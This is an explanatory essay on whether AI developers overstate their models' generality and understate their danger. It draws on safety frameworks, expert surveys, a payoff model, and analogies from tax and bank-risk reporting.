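# Do AI developers rate their own models high on AGI and low on risk?

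## The two kinds of scale and who assigns the ratings

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system roughly as capable as people across most cognitive work. Definitions differ, and no public body rules on which systems qualify, so the companies that build the leading models say for themselves how close they have come. They also judge how dangerous their models are. Most have published safety policies that define levels of danger by what a model could do or help someone do, such as make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended computer network. A higher level commits the company to more precautions.

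Both kinds of rating appeared on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended a press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. OpenAI published its risk ratings in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, giving test results and the danger levels it has assigned. OpenAI rated Astra Critical, its highest level, in cybersecurity, High, the next level down, in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research.

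A developer has a reason to overstate how general its model is, because a claim of AGI can bring money and prestige. It also has a reason to understate how dangerous the model is, because a high danger level brings costs. Whether developers act on these incentives is harder to tell and depends on how the two kinds of scale work.

### AGI scales

An AGI scale is any ladder, definition or benchmark used to judge how close a model is to AGI. One of the best known comes from OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles that defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that this requires a system both to be capable across many kinds of work and to do that work without a person directing every action. The definition has no list of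 occupations or pass mark, so whoever applies it must decide how much work is "most", whether manual work counts, and how much human help a "highly autonomous" system may have. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days before the Astra launch, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Fiedel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposed replacing the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI with separate ratings for performance and generality. An Emerging system performs as well as or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A Competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert system the 90th and a Virtuoso system the 99th, and a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. Systems are also rated as narrow or general, so a chess engine can be Superhuman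 and narrow. A general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The researchers rated the chatbots of the time, including ChatGPT and Google's own Bard, as Emerging AGI, and judged that no system had yet reached Competent AGI. They described what a benchmark for these levels would need but did not supply one, so the ratings still depend on someone's judgement.

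Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had shown staff its own five-stage scale of progress toward AGI. The stages are, in order: chatbots; "reasoners", which solve problems at the level of a highly educated person; agents, which act on a user's behalf; innovators, which help to invent things; and systems that can do the work of a whole organization. Executives told staff that OpenAI was at the first stage and close to the second.

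The same model can rate differently on these scales, so whether a company can say it has reached AGI depends partly on which scale it chooses. A system that matches the median skilled adult at most desk work but needs a person to direct each step would be Competent AGI in the DeepMind table. It would not meet the Charter's definition, because it neither outperforms people nor works on its own, and it would be somewhere around the second of OpenAI's five stages.

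It is also unclear who has the authority to announce that a company has reached AGI. OpenAI said for years that its board would determine when the company had done so. In September 2026, its president gave reporters a personal view, and Business Standard noted that OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim of AGI. Some contracts attach consequences to the term, but otherwise claiming AGI normally doesn't oblige a developer to do anything, such as publish a test, add a precaution or delay a release. OpenAI's Charter does promise that the company will stop competing with another safety-minded project and start assisting it, but only if that project comes close to AGI before OpenAI does.

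### Risk tiers

A risk tier is a level of dangerous capability defined in a developer's safety policy. Once a model reaches it, the policy requires safeguards such as tighter security around the model, refusal of some requests, monitoring or restricted access. The threshold is the written description of the capability that places a model in the tier. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with published policies, nine of which set capability thresholds. These thresholds most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

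OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two tiers, High and Critical, in each of three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and a Critical capability opens a new route with no ready precedent. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In cybersecurity, for example, a model reaches High if it can automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. One way to reach Critical is to find and build working "zero-day" exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers) of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems, without human intervention.

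OpenAI must have adequate safeguards for a High model before releasing it. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development, whether or not it plans a release. The 2025 text commits the company to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate at the Critical level.

A rating under the framework begins with automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI sets in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the tier. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes as a team of internal safety leaders. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials or tests by outsiders. In addition to the scores, OpenAI relies on "holistic judgment based on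 the totality of available evidence", including evidence about how sound the tests are.

The advisory group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or someone he designates makes the decisions. The same leadership appoints the group's members and chair and can decide without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review these decisions and require reports, and the board can reverse the decisions. OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes these checks more loosely. It says the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee.

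OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing, the results in each category and its reasons for releasing a model, along with the safeguards if the model is beyond High. It may redact or summarize any of this. For example, the Astra card reports four tests of laboratory knowledge for the High tier in biology, and Astra exceeded the indicative threshold on three. On virology troubleshooting it scored about 56% against a threshold of 31%, which approximates the 80th percentile of experts. On repairing published laboratory protocols it scored about 41% against a threshold of 54%. OpenAI decided to treat the model as High as a precaution, and added that laboratory studies with people might change that conclusion. A precautionary rating like this means that the developer cannot rule out the higher tier but has not shown that the model meets the threshold for that tier.

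OpenAI announced Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity in *Path to Astra* on 1 September, two days before the launch, and said that the tier required stronger safeguards. The company encrypted the model's files, monitored all internal use of Astra with tools, and paused non-compliant work until it met the requirements. Axios reported that OpenAI had already slowed the release to add safety testing. The company also limited the most powerful cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. Constantin (2026) put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. As her title indicates, OpenAI was revising the framework itself by then.

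Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, started from a similar design. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy defined capability levels and sets of required mitigations, called AI Safety Levels, for each one. Anthropic also committed to pause if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. One threshold in version 2.2, which METR reproduces, was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create or obtain, and then deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under that version, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, made the final determination.

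Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version that took effect on 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), centres on two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for the company's safety work, and Anthropic announced in April that it had achieved two of them. Risk Reports describe the models' capabilities, the threats that matter and the safeguards in place, and assess the remaining risk. The policy has rules for publishing and redacting these reports and for choosing external reviewers, while the AI Safety Levels now have an appendix of notes. Anthropic's ratings have thus become less like levels on a scale and more like conclusions argued for in reports that Anthropic still writes itself.

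Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Each level is the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm by one of the main paths the company has identified. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, which METR quotes, has separate levels for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment, meaning a model that acts against its developers' intentions. In an earlier version, from February 2025, Google said that several internal councils, including an AGI Safety Council, would approve the response when a model came near a level. Google publishes its findings in model cards, its equivalent of system cards, and for some models in separate reports. METR counts DeepMind, like OpenAI, among the developers with conditions for halting both deployment and development.

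The companies' thresholds are not interchangeable, although they sound alike. OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns whether a novice could create a known threat with the model's help, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's version 2.2 also required significant help with deploying the weapon. DeepMind's first level for such weapons concerns the expected harm that the model adds over a baseline without generative AI. A model could therefore be above one company's threshold and below another's even if every rater were honest.

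California's Senate Bill 53, in the passage that METR quotes, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, including an account of how they define and assess thresholds. This legal backing gives a risk tier more weight than a remark at a press briefing. But the developer still drafts the thresholds and decides which of them its model has crossed. Self-classification means that the developer itself decides where its model stands on a scale.

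### Two suspicions, and three ways to shade a rating

Shading means rating a model higher or lower than the evidence supports, knowingly or not. Developers are suspected of shading upward on AGI and downward on risk, and either could be true without the other. A company that exaggerates everything its models can do would overstate both their generality and their danger. Another might be careful in rating its models on AGI but lax about biological risk. So even if Brockman spoke too soon about AGI, that wouldn't be evidence about OpenAI's virology tests.

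The Astra launch only partly fits the suspicion that developers rate their own models high on AGI and low on risk. The company's president welcomed the AGI era, but the company also gave the model its highest danger rating in cybersecurity and accepted the burdens that came with it. The rating below High in AI self-improvement seems more consistent with the suspicion, though it could also be low because the capability is low.

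The most serious accusation is that a company deliberately misreports a result, either by publishing a different one or by withholding it. Public documents will rarely prove this. Proof would require internal records, a witness, or an outsider who repeats the test and gets a different answer.

Motivated judgement under uncertainty is a milder charge, and a more plausible one given how these decisions are made. People who do not know how capable or risky a model is may settle on the answer that suits them. OpenAI's procedure allows for this because the scores need interpretation, and the executive who decides on the release appoints the people who interpret them. A single lenient judgement is weak evidence of bias because it may be correct. A long run of close decisions that all favoured the company would be much stronger evidence.

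A developer can also shade a rating through its choice of definitions or tests, and here every published number may be true. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the organization ARC Prize, puts a model into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard test and 99.9% with a custom setup that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next, Business Standard reported. Somebody who quotes only the higher figure has said nothing false. (ARC Prize itself said that the result was not proof of AGI.)

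Developers make similar choices in danger tests. Astra scored about 63% on one biology test, a set of 60 questions on hands-on laboratory knowledge, which was well under the 80% mark. But it had refused many of the questions, and OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to avoid underestimating what the model knows. That raised the score to 90%. This choice pushed the danger rating up, the opposite of what one would expect if OpenAI were trying to rate its model low on risk. A change to the biology tests for the Critical tier is harder to interpret. OpenAI replaced two of its three earlier tests with three new ones, and Astra stayed below the Critical mark on all four tests in the new set. OpenAI reported results on the retired tests one last time, so outsiders can compare the old set with the new.

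## The case that developers gain by claiming high capability and low risk

The suspicion that developers skew their ratings is a claim about incentives. It depends on five assumptions: claiming AGI brings rewards, a high risk tier brings burdens, different people act on the two ratings, the evidence leaves room for judgement, and outsiders rarely catch a wrong rating. If all five hold, a developer gains by rating its model high on AGI and low on risk, and it can do so without anyone lying.

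### The incentives

Claims about AGI plausibly attract money. Investors buy a share of future profits, and a system that could do most paid work would have an enormous market. Engineers may want to work where they expect the breakthrough, and customers may prefer a supplier they won't soon have to replace. But a very capable model would attract all these people without the label, so it is hard to isolate what the claim adds. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, graded seven leading companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2025). The index noted that companies claimed they would reach AGI within the decade, but only three of the seven (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. That imbalance fits the suspicion that developers overstate capability and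 understate risk, although a company that runs no tests has failed to assess its risks rather than understated them.

The burdens of a high tier are better documented. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, described them in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Anthropic added filters to its production systems to stop people from using its models to make chemical and biological weapons. Staff had to keep the filters cheap and fast, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, rule on exemptions, and get partners who sell access to the models to apply the same rules. The next tier would have been far more burdensome. People generally understood it to require protecting the model's files from state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance of reaching that tier within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without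 pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it to a similar degree.

The two ratings also matter to different people. Investors and customers hear about AGI at a launch or during a funding round. The risk tier matters most to the staff who must build the safeguards, to regulators and to people who worry about the technology. Developers publish both ratings, so anyone can compare them, but an investor who likes the AGI rating has little reason to study the risk tier.

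Developers have room for judgement in what Karnofsky calls the "grey zone", where they can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the relevant risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A reasonable person could have defended either rating throughout that period. Anthropic chose the higher, more expensive rating, but a company in the same position could have chosen the lower one in good faith.

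Outsiders are also poorly placed to object. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, discusses a dispute over whether OpenAI had applied its own framework correctly, and observes that no independent body could settle it before the model shipped. Watchorn and Frederiksen, of the digital-rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, point out that when a company controls its thresholds, definitions and tests, outsiders can't tell whether a lower risk rating reflects a safer model or changed criteria.

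Under the old policy, placing a model in the next tier could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, with little visible benefit to the public. Karnofsky reports that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that the safeguards were on track. He also wrote that he didn't think Anthropic had actually made unreasonable calls. His account is good evidence that the incentive exists inside at least one company and that people there notice it. It is weaker evidence on whether anyone gave in, since he was judging decisions he had a part in. He also had a reason to report the pressure, since it was one of his arguments for the new policy.

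### Who holds this view

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence of opinion. In autumn 2024, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and the University of Oxford invited 379 experts to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). 166 experts took part, and roughly 120 answered the questions on conflicts of interest and on who should set thresholds.

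The survey statement closest to the suspicion was that AI companies may, "intentionally or unintentionally", downplay risks to stay below risk thresholds. Responses averaged 1.44, about midway between "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree". The statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set averaged 1.54, the second-highest score in the survey. The proposal that companies alone should set thresholds averaged −1.43, the lowest score.

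These numbers show that the worry is widespread, but they are weak evidence of how often companies act on the incentive, because it is easy to agree that companies *may* downplay risks. The respondents were also less hostile to self-assessment than the critics' slogans suggest. They mildly agreed (0.79) that companies should assess whether their own systems exceed thresholds, though they preferred accredited third parties (1.28). Employees of private firms agreed less than everyone else (0.67 against 1.46) that the limits of current evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and apply. The 54 respondents who agreed to be named include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, employees of Google and Microsoft, and Karnofsky, who gave the Carnegie Endowment as his affiliation. Schuett and colleagues kept the answers anonymous, so no one can attribute a particular view to any of them.

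Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, says that AI companies should not grade their own homework. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to companies' safety policies, quotes him and adds that the companies also write the grading standards. GovAI made the same comparison in an assessment of Anthropic's new policy that was favourable on balance. Watchorn and Frederiksen argue that a company may find it easier to revise its framework than to delay an important model.

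Gallagher recounts a stronger prediction that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht made in July 2024. They argued that the investors and computing suppliers behind billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate safety commitments that cut into returns. Even a company that began with safety as its motive would have to behave like a profit maximizer to stay at the frontier. On their account, it would make little difference whether the people in charge were conscientious.

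### When shading pays

A simple formula makes the argument easier to test. Suppose a developer cares only about money, and that its payoff from a pair of ratings is

payoff = V(a) − C(t) − pF − qG

Here *a* is the capability the developer claims on an AGI scale, and V(a) is what that claim is worth in investment, recruitment and sales. *t* is the risk tier the developer assigns, and C(t) is the cost of the safeguards and delay that come with that tier. The remaining terms are expected penalties. A developer that overclaims on AGI faces a penalty of F with probability *p*, and one that underrates the risk faces a penalty of G with probability *q*. For simplicity, we assume that nobody punishes an honest rating by mistake, so both penalty terms are zero for an honest developer.

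Now write a* and t* for the ratings that the evidence supports. An honest developer receives V(a*) − C(t*). Raising the AGI claim from a* to some higher *a* pays when

V(a) − V(a*) > pF

and lowering the risk tier from t* to some lower *t* pays when

C(t*) − C(t) > qG

Shading is profitable when the extra income or the saved cost exceeds the expected penalty. Dividing the saving by G gives the break-even probability for the risk tier, the value of *q* above which shading loses money. If the saving is larger than G, the result is greater than one, and no amount of enforcement would deter the developer.

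The two conditions need different remedies. Existing definitions of AGI are so loose that a claim to have reached it is hard to prove false, so pF is probably small and even a modest gain from an inflated claim would exceed it. A developer can save a great deal by claiming a low risk tier, and whether it gains overall depends on *q* and G.

The difference in audiences matters because the formula treats the two decisions as separate, which is right only if the AGI claim has no effect on how people receive the risk tier. If the same people study both, they have reason to question a company that announces AGI and then reports a low tier. The AGI claim would then raise *q*, and the developer would have to count that increase against making the claim.

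In an invented example, a developer has an annual turnover of $70 billion, and one new model brings in $7 billion a year. The evidence places the model in a higher tier, and the required safeguards would delay its release by eight weeks. The delay costs $7 billion × 8/52, or about $1.08 billion. A regulator can fine the company at most 3% of turnover, or $2.1 billion. The developer therefore gains by underrating the model unless it expects the chance of the full fine to be at least 1.08/2.1, or about 51%.

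The break-even probability is the model's share of turnover, times the fraction of a year lost, divided by the rate of the fine, which is 0.1 × (8/52) ÷ 0.03, or 51%. Turnover cancels out, so the result would be the same for a company a tenth of the size. A longer delay quickly weakens the deterrent, and at about 16 weeks shading pays even if the maximum fine is certain. A lenient regulator also weakens it. If the usual fine were half the maximum, $1.05 billion, it would fall just short of what the developer saves by avoiding an eight-week delay.

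A fixed fine of $1 million per violation never deters this developer, because a regulator would have to prove more than a thousand separate violations to cancel out the saving. Gallagher makes the same complaint about California's SB 53, which caps fines at that amount. The 3% figure corresponds to a ceiling in the European Union's AI Act.

Both kinds of fine punish breaches of legal duties, such as the duty to follow a published framework. Misrating a model is not an offence in itself, and a lenient judgement that follows the company's own procedure may not breach any duty. Even if a regulator had an 80% chance of noticing the misrating, then an 80% chance of proving that it breached a duty, and then an 80% chance of imposing the maximum fine, the overall chance would be 51%, which only just reaches the break-even point. Actual regulators would probably do worse.

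The example may also exaggerate the gain from shading. It treats the delayed revenue as lost profit, although the company saves the cost of serving customers during those weeks and may win some of the sales later. If the true loss were half as large, the break-even probability would fall to about 26%. (Counting the running cost of the safeguards would push it back up.)

More importantly, the formula leaves out reputation, accidents and staff. Customers might leave a company that had underrated a dangerous model's risk, and legislators might respond with stricter rules. If these reactions cost the invented developer another $5 billion after exposure, G would rise to $7.1 billion and the break-even probability would drop to about 15%. A developer that underrates a model's risk also releases it with weaker safeguards, which makes an accident more likely, and it may have to pay for an accident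 even if nobody checks the rating. Employees who object can leave or tell outsiders, which raises *q*. Karnofsky thinks that embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews give people at Anthropic a strong incentive to meet its published safety goals. The formula can't show that developers want to shade their ratings, and is best read as showing that fines alone are unlikely to stop one that does.

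### Evidence from taxes and banks

Other industries offer better data on how companies behave when one audience rewards them for reporting a high number and another penalizes them for it. American corporations report their profits separately to shareholders, who want them to be high, and to the tax authorities, who tax them. Desai (2003), in *The Divergence between Book Income and Tax Income*, examined the gap between the two figures during the 1980s and 1990s. Much of this gap is legitimate because the two reports follow different rules. Desai therefore started with the taxable income of corporations with more than $250 million in assets and added back the amounts due to three known differences: depreciation, earnings kept abroad, and deductions when employees exercised stock options.

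These had historically explained the whole gap, but by the late 1990s they no longer did. In 1998 they accounted for about $133 billion of it and left $154.4 billion unexplained, equal to 33.7% of taxable income. The pattern was consistent with growing use of tax shelters, which reduce taxable income on paper. Desai also considered whether companies were inflating the profits they reported to shareholders, and found that this could not fully explain the pattern. Either practice would count as shading in this analogy, because companies would be adjusting a reported figure in their own favor, whether for the tax authorities or for investors.

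The result depends on how well Desai measured the legitimate differences. He says his figures probably understate the effect of depreciation, which would make the unexplained part too large. In a later review of this research, Hanlon and Shevlin stress that a difference between the two incomes is a concern only because misleading or fraudulent activity may lie behind it. They also conclude that forcing companies to use one measure of income would probably not reduce sheltering, and would deprive investors of information. Likewise, a developer that rates a model high on an AGI scale and low on a risk scale has done nothing suspicious if the definitions account for the gap. Only a gap that the definitions leave unexplained is grounds for suspicion.

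The bank studies are a closer match for risk tiers, because banks estimate their own risks and those estimates determine how costly the rules are. Regulators require a bank to fund part of its lending with its owners' money, called capital, so that it can absorb losses. Under the Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, a bank could either apply standard risk weights or use its own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default within a year. The lower the bank's own estimates, the less capital it needed.

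Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied 1,603 German banks, of which 45 chose to use their own models to set capital requirements. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years these banks had some loans under the new, model-based system and others under the old one. They estimated the probability of default for both kinds of loan, but the estimates set capital requirements only for loans under the new system. The researchers could therefore compare estimates made under the two systems for the same firm in the same year. For instance, two banks might have lent to the same manufacturer, the first under the new system and the second under the old one, in which case only the first would save money by estimating a low probability of default.

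For the same firm in the same year, banks' estimates of default risk were 22% to 29% lower when those estimates determined the bank's capital requirement. The loans were no safer, and losses on them were similar or higher. The banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests they knew about the risk but left it out of the estimates they gave the regulator. Across the safest quarter of loans under the new system, the average estimated probability of default was 0.06%, while the actual default rate was 0.53%. Behn and colleagues calculated that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for these portfolios by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

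The underestimates were also largest where banks had most to gain from them. They were worse at banks short of capital and for low-risk borrowers, where a small change in the estimate has a large effect on the capital requirement. This makes honest error a less likely explanation, because there is no obvious reason for such errors to follow the incentive. The researchers say their paper is not about outright fraud. The bias came in with new loans, rather than through banks simply cutting their estimates when existing loans moved to the new system. Bank staff may have given less weight to unfavourable information that is hard to quantify, such as doubts about a firm's management. This would closely resemble a developer's motivated judgement about an AI model in the grey zone.

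Behn and colleagues report that Plosser and Santos (2014) and Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) confirm their findings in different settings. According to *Banks Next Top Model* (2022), Begley and his co-authors found that banks with larger trading operations at the start of 2006 tended to underreport risk more from then until 2013. The same paper found that when the United States changed its rules to capture banks' market risk better, underreporting rose by 50% while reported risk fell by 35%. Banks that had underreported more in the past were also less likely to report switching to a model that would raise their capital requirements.

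AI developers may also understate risk, perhaps more than German banks did, because they have more opportunity. German supervisors approved each bank risk model in advance, required at least three years of internal use, and expected banks to adjust models whose estimates did not match actual defaults. No comparable authority checks a developer's risk tiers before release.

But the analogy has serious limits. Researchers can measure a bank's bias because it makes thousands of loans and learns within a few years which borrowers defaulted. A developer assigns only a handful of tiers a year, and the harms in question are rare or have never happened, so nobody could run the German test on AI companies, and a real bias might never show up in the statistics. Developers also publish their tiers for customers, journalists and rivals to read, whereas a bank's default estimates go to its regulator.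 That publicity could discourage developers from skewing their ratings, or reward them for skewing them in a different way. Finally, a default probability is one well-defined quantity, while the AGI scale and the risk tier may measure different things.

The interest rates in the German study were informative because they showed what the banks believed when the regulator's formula was not at stake. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer would be conduct that depends on the true level of danger, such as how tightly it restricts a model inside the company or what it tells cybersecurity customers the model can do. Treating a model as dangerous internally while rating it harmless in public would be far stronger evidence of shading than a low rating alone.

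### Why a costly rating is more credible than a free claim

A developer's incentives affect how much an outsider should believe each rating. Courts in many countries give extra weight to a statement against interest, which is one that harmed the person who made it, because people seldom say damaging things about themselves unless they believe them. If high risk tiers hurt developers, a high risk rating is a statement against interest. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra in cybersecurity led to encryption, monitoring and paused work, so it is more believable than Brockman's welcome to the AGI era.

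The strength of a rating as evidence depends on how likely a developer would be to give it if it were false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a model belongs in a high tier. Developers assign that tier 60% of the time when it is warranted and only 5% of the time when it isn't, because the high tier is expensive. If the developer assigns the high tier, the outsider's estimate should rise to about 84%. If the developer assigns the lower tier, it should fall to about 15%. The lower rating, which is the convenient one for the developer, is therefore still some evidence, but it leaves considerable doubt.

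Outsiders learn little from a claim that developers can make without penalty, even though it might well be true. Suppose developers with an AGI-level model announce it 90% of the time, and developers without one make the same announcement 80% of the time because nothing deters them. An outsider who gave a developer a 30% chance of having such a model should raise that to about 33% after hearing the announcement.

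This reasoning holds only if a high risk rating hurts the developer more than it helps. If customers or investors are impressed by a dangerous model, the rating is not clearly against the developer's interest. It also matters whether the rating is precautionary, because a developer that assigns a risk tier as a precaution admits less than one that finds its model has reached that tier.

Changes that make it easier to rate honestly can also make the ratings less persuasive. In the formula, a smaller gap between C(t*) and C(t) reduces the gain from shading. Karnofsky defended Anthropic's new policy partly on this ground, arguing that the company will find it easier to be honest about risk when a bad finding no longer triggers severe self-imposed consequences. But a high rating is less convincing to outsiders when it has few consequences for the company. GovAI made this point about the pause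 commitment that Anthropic dropped, arguing that an actual pause would have been "a credible signal" that the company took the risks seriously, and that a report that calls the risk unacceptable while justifying deployment will not get the same reaction.

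## The case that a high danger rating also sells

Some critics believe that calling a model dangerous advertises its power, so a developer gains overall by rating its models high on both AGI and risk. If they are right, companies would still have a self-interested reason to distort their risk ratings, as skeptics suspect, but they would be overstating the risk rather than playing it down.

### Publicity and regulatory capture

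Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, called this kind of publicity "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) describes criti-hype as criticism of a technology that relies on the hype around it and adds to that hype. For example, someone who warns that chatbots will soon control whole electorates has accepted the sales pitch about what chatbots can do. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* introduced Vinsel's idea by remarking that people talk of ruinous technology "when they're selling something".

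Vinsel was complaining mainly about critics, who spread a company's claims for free. A company that issues the warning itself has a more direct interest. Allison Morrow of CNN called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "a salesman" who gains by making his product seem "so powerful it's scary". She was writing about an estimate for which he had cited no research, and Where's Your Ed At's *Sincerity Wins The War* quotes her with approval. The charge is older than today's chatbots, and *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) records critics who thought Elon Musk talked about AI risk to increase sales. The survey replies that the commercial race is hard to stop and that people in it should voice their concerns.

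A separate charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry bends public rules to its own benefit. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get rules that would hurt start-ups. A month later Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model to run a spying campaign, and a US senator reacted with alarm. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the senator that people seeking regulatory capture were manipulating him, and that they really aimed to regulate open-source models out of existence.

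*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) lists several ways talk of existential risk could help technology companies. Such talk could make the technology look sophisticated and encourage investment. It could also let executives dominate the discussion of regulation and call for laws against future dangers, while avoiding both laws on the products they already sell and questions about copyright and surveillance.

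A company could seek publicity without seeking regulatory capture, or the reverse. For publicity, it should stress the danger of its own model, preferably at launch and with a way to buy it. If it wants regulatory capture, it should stress the danger of everyone's models, especially those of cheaper rivals, and support rules that it can afford and they can't. A rule that costs every developer $50 million a year would take 0.07% of the revenue of a company that takes in $70 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that takes in $100 million.

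A self-assigned risk tier is poorly suited to regulatory capture because it binds only the company that assigns it. The company could show the rating to legislators as evidence that the technology needs regulating, but an honest rating would serve that purpose as well as an inflated one. A rule that suits large developers also isn't necessarily bad. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government and sells none, argues that releasing a dangerous model's weights (the files anyone needs to run it) creates an irreversible risk of misuse. LeCun attributes a similar position to self-interest, though he had an interest of his own, since his employer gave away the weights of its models. The capture charge may be correct about lobbying, but it provides little evidence about whether a particular rating is too high. The publicity charge implies a firmer prediction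 about ratings.

### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote text by predicting one word after another. The company worried that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam, so it published only a small version and withheld the full model. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. Newspapers reported that OpenAI had built a text generator too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused the company of seeking those headlines.

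OpenAI sold nothing, so it earned nothing directly from the episode. Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company that July, but it had other reasons to, including OpenAI's agreement to run its work on Microsoft's cloud. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two young computer scientists from Brown University, published their own copy of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI alone therefore could not have held back the danger, if there was one, for long. In November OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The model may never have been very dangerous, or the delay may have given people time to prepare.

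OpenAI attracted attention by withholding GPT-2 in 2019, whatever the company intended. This is poor evidence that a high danger rating helps sell a model, because OpenAI had no risk tiers at the time and no product to sell.

### Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

Anthropic had customers when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* recounts that Anthropic considered the model so capable at cyberattacks that it launched an initiative of more than $100 million to "secure the world's most critical software". Anthropic gave access to a small group of major companies instead of the general public. Its earnings from the preview are not publicly known. The initiative cost Anthropic money, but it may also have won the company some large customers.

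*Against credulous AI hype*, a sceptical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that readers should treat model releases and their documentation as "advertising designed primarily to attract customers and investors", though it concedes that an advertisement can still be true. It also disputes some of Anthropic's claims about turning software flaws into working attacks. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus challenges the alarm that followed when METR added Mythos to its graph of the length of tasks AI models can complete. He considers Mythos close to the existing trend on an index that combines results from many kinds of test into one general capability score.

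AISI, an outside evaluator, did find something new. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up from earlier ones at a time when cyber performance was already improving rapidly. AISI had no stake in Anthropic's sales and had tested models' cyber skills since 2023. But 3 successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also quotes a description of the simulated network as "small" and "weakly defended".

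AISI and Marcus can both be right. One reason is that a general index dilutes a jump in any single skill. Suppose an index is the plain average of ten subjects, and a model scores 30 points above trend in cybersecurity and exactly on trend in the other nine. The index will be only 3 points above trend, which is easy to mistake for noise. (Real indexes use more elaborate statistics, but a jump in one subject still counts for only part of the total.)

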